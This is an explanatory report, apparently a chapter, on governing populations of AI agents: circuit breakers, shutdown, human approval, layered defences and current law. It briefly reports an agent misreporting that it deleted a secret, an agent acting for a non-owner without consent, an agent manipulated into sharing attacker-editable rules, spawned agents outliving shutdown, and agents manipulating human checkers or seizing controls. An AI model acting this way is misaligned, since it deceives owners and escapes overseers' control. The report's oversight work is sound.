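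A developer that holds its best model in reserve gives up revenue, and a competitor may release something just as capable a month later. The reserve model also gets little practice at judging real agents because it has little exposure to them. The developer could let it practice on recorded interactions, without letting any live agent learn from the model. Both of Chassang's proposals rest on analogies with medicine and warfare, and nobody has yet tested them on a population of agents.

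### Finding the cause and the people responsible

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons investigators may be unable to work out which actions led to a failure. Part of the record may be missing. The record may be complete but too long for anyone to find the step that mattered. Or no single step may have caused the harm, because it came from many reasonable actions together, as with the lorries outside the hospital. Better logs and search tools help with the first two problems but not the third, so the organisations have to agree beforehand who will answer for the result in such cases.

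Finding the cause doesn't settle who is to blame. The agent that wrongly reported deleting a secret had reset its email program at the request of a researcher who wasn't its owner, without the owner's consent. According to Shapira and colleagues, one could blame the researcher who asked for the reset, the agent that carried it out, the owner who hadn't restricted what strangers could request, the software developers who had allowed such broad access, or the company that had trained the model to be so obliging.

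Contact between agents makes this harder. In another case, someone got an agent they didn't own to store a link to rules they could edit at any time. The agent then shared the link with a second agent, unprompted. That person could now partly control the second agent's behaviour without ever having dealt with it. If every owner were liable for their agent, victims would at least know whom to sue, but an owner in this position might have had no way to prevent the harm.

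### Stopping agents and starting them again

Some harms spread too fast for a person to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which automated trading contributed, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when prices move too far. Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for AI agents too. These would first slow down particular agents or raise the cost of their actions, and would pause all non-essential activity only in an emergency.

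A circuit breaker has to be very accurate if pausing is harmful. One that checks a city's deliveries every minute and gives a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would halt them unnecessarily about once a week. An hour's pause is usually tolerable for investors selling shares, but may be too long for a patient waiting for medicine. Designers would need to exempt urgent deliveries and stop agents from labelling everything urgent.

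An order to stop also has to reach every agent. An agent may have started others, which can keep running after it shuts down. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the order from each agent to those it started, giving each agent a time limit after which it shuts itself down, and capping how many can run at once. Asking agents to stop may not be enough, since agents that would wait for permission when alone may act without it when they expect others to act. Cancelling their access to what they need, such as the loading bays, is safer.

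Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, and that irreversible actions may be impossible to roll back. A marketplace can make more actions reversible by adding a delay before a purchase becomes final, but this would also slow every honest purchase.

Restarting the agents can bring the problem back. A bad majority can persist after the agents that created it are gone, and files can pass a bad idea to agents that had no part in the original problem. Chassang recommends tracking everything a misbehaving agent created or opened and keeping other agents away from it. Operators could then restore agents from copies saved before the incident and restart them a few at a time, checking that each group behaves normally before adding more.

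### Decisions that can stay with people

People can't approve every action that a large population of agents takes. If 100 agents each ask for permission every ten minutes, they make 600 requests an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request can handle 30 an hour, so 20 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. Fewer reviewers would have to rush and would probably end up approving almost everything. If only one request in ten needed human approval, two reviewers would be enough.

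The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accepts that people can't continuously oversee all agents at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. In one of its case studies, the company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a person audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed solution. People handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes, themselves.

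This would be harder for a city with many owners than for Dayos, which runs its own system and can reverse most mistakes. The city could start by sorting decisions by how long they can wait.

| Time available | Decision | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Slow down or pause agents that cross a set limit | An automatic program |
| Minutes to hours | Approve an irreversible action, or lift a pause | A trained person on duty |
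| Days | Establish the cause of an incident and readmit suspended agents | Investigators independent of the owners |
| Weeks or months | Change the common goal, the limits or the rules for joining | The council, after hearing from residents |

In this arrangement, people set the limits that the automatic program enforces, but they don't make the fastest decisions themselves. They can set those limits calmly and in public, well before an emergency.

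Giving people the final say helps only if they can judge the agents' decisions. Reviewers who approve hundreds of correct decisions may come to trust the agents too much and lose that skill. IMDA suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule an agent. This can reveal reviewers who provide no real oversight, such as those who approve everything within three seconds. Reid and colleagues also propose reserving some decisions for people to make without the agents, so that they stay in practice.

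### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combine many of these measures into one system. They worry that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents with complementary skills. For example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could produce alone. No developer would have built the network's combined abilities on purpose, so they might become dangerous without anyone noticing.

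One proposal has four layers of defence. The first is the design of the market where the agents deal with one another, including verified identities, shared records and circuit breakers. Agents would also have to put down a deposit before taking on risky work and would lose it if they behaved badly. The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to manipulation and a reliable way to switch it off. The third is monitoring by people and AI systems, including a search for clusters of agents that are rapidly gaining abilities together. The fourth is external regulation through liability, insurance and international agreements.

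The market would operate inside a sandbox, an environment that limits contact with the outside world. A completely sealed sandbox would be safest but of little use, since its agents could not get a parcel delivered. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a semi-permeable one, in which agents would get outside information only through approved channels and people would check important outputs, such as payments, before they took effect. Every channel that makes the market useful can also let harm out, and capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking the outputs.

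Several layers of oversight protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each independently stop 90% of harmful plans, only 1 in 10,000 gets through. But if 1% of harmful plans exploit a weakness all four share, at least 1 in 100 gets through. Such a weakness is quite possible if the agents, their monitors and the judges that decide on deposits all run on similar models.

The evidence for the layers is uneven. Penalties worked in the simulated Cournot market, which supports part of the first layer. The second layer, the safety of individual agents, has received the most research. Small experiments support monitoring, but the search for clusters of rising ability is still only an idea. Liability and insurance have a long record with companies but not with populations of agents. Nobody has shown that the four layers work together, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge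 that many of the measures don't yet exist in practical form.

Safety checks could also put careful owners at a disadvantage, because they make agents slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents. They also warn that someone has to run the central registry and the circuit breakers, and that a company, a government or the agents themselves could seize them and use them against everyone else.

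### What law and official guidance cover

Current law mostly deals with one model or system at a time. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026). These powers could expose a dangerous model, but a model that passes every test can still cause problems when many copies of it act at once, such as jamming a street.

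Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but an amendment postponed the duties for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. A single system may contain several agents, but standards bodies have not worked out what overseeing them should involve. ISO/IEC 42105, the draft international guidance on human oversight, doesn't treat a system of several agents as a unit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that engineers still need to define where in a chain of agents a person can meaningfully intervene, and that researchers need to measure how well people do it.

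The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. The institute recognised that coordination between agents can produce new behaviour, and that people can't meaningfully supervise long-running agents in real time. The initiative's priorities include agent identity and authorisation, which any oversight of a population would need.

Singapore's guidance comes closest to addressing groups. The first version, from January 2026, advised organisations to test the multi-agent system as a whole and release agents gradually, as Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains. The May version added a section on miscoordination, conflict, collusion and "agent sprawl", in which an organisation creates more agents than it can keep track of. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore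 Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

This guidance is mainly for organisations that deploy agents, and IMDA acknowledges that outcomes become harder to test and predict when agents deal with other organisations' systems. Even if 50 companies each follow it perfectly, their lorries can still block the hospital. Preventing that takes someone who can count all the lorries and has the authority to hold some back. A city council could do both on its own streets. A marketplace could do the same for the agents that trade on it, but no one can do so for agents that meet on the open internet.
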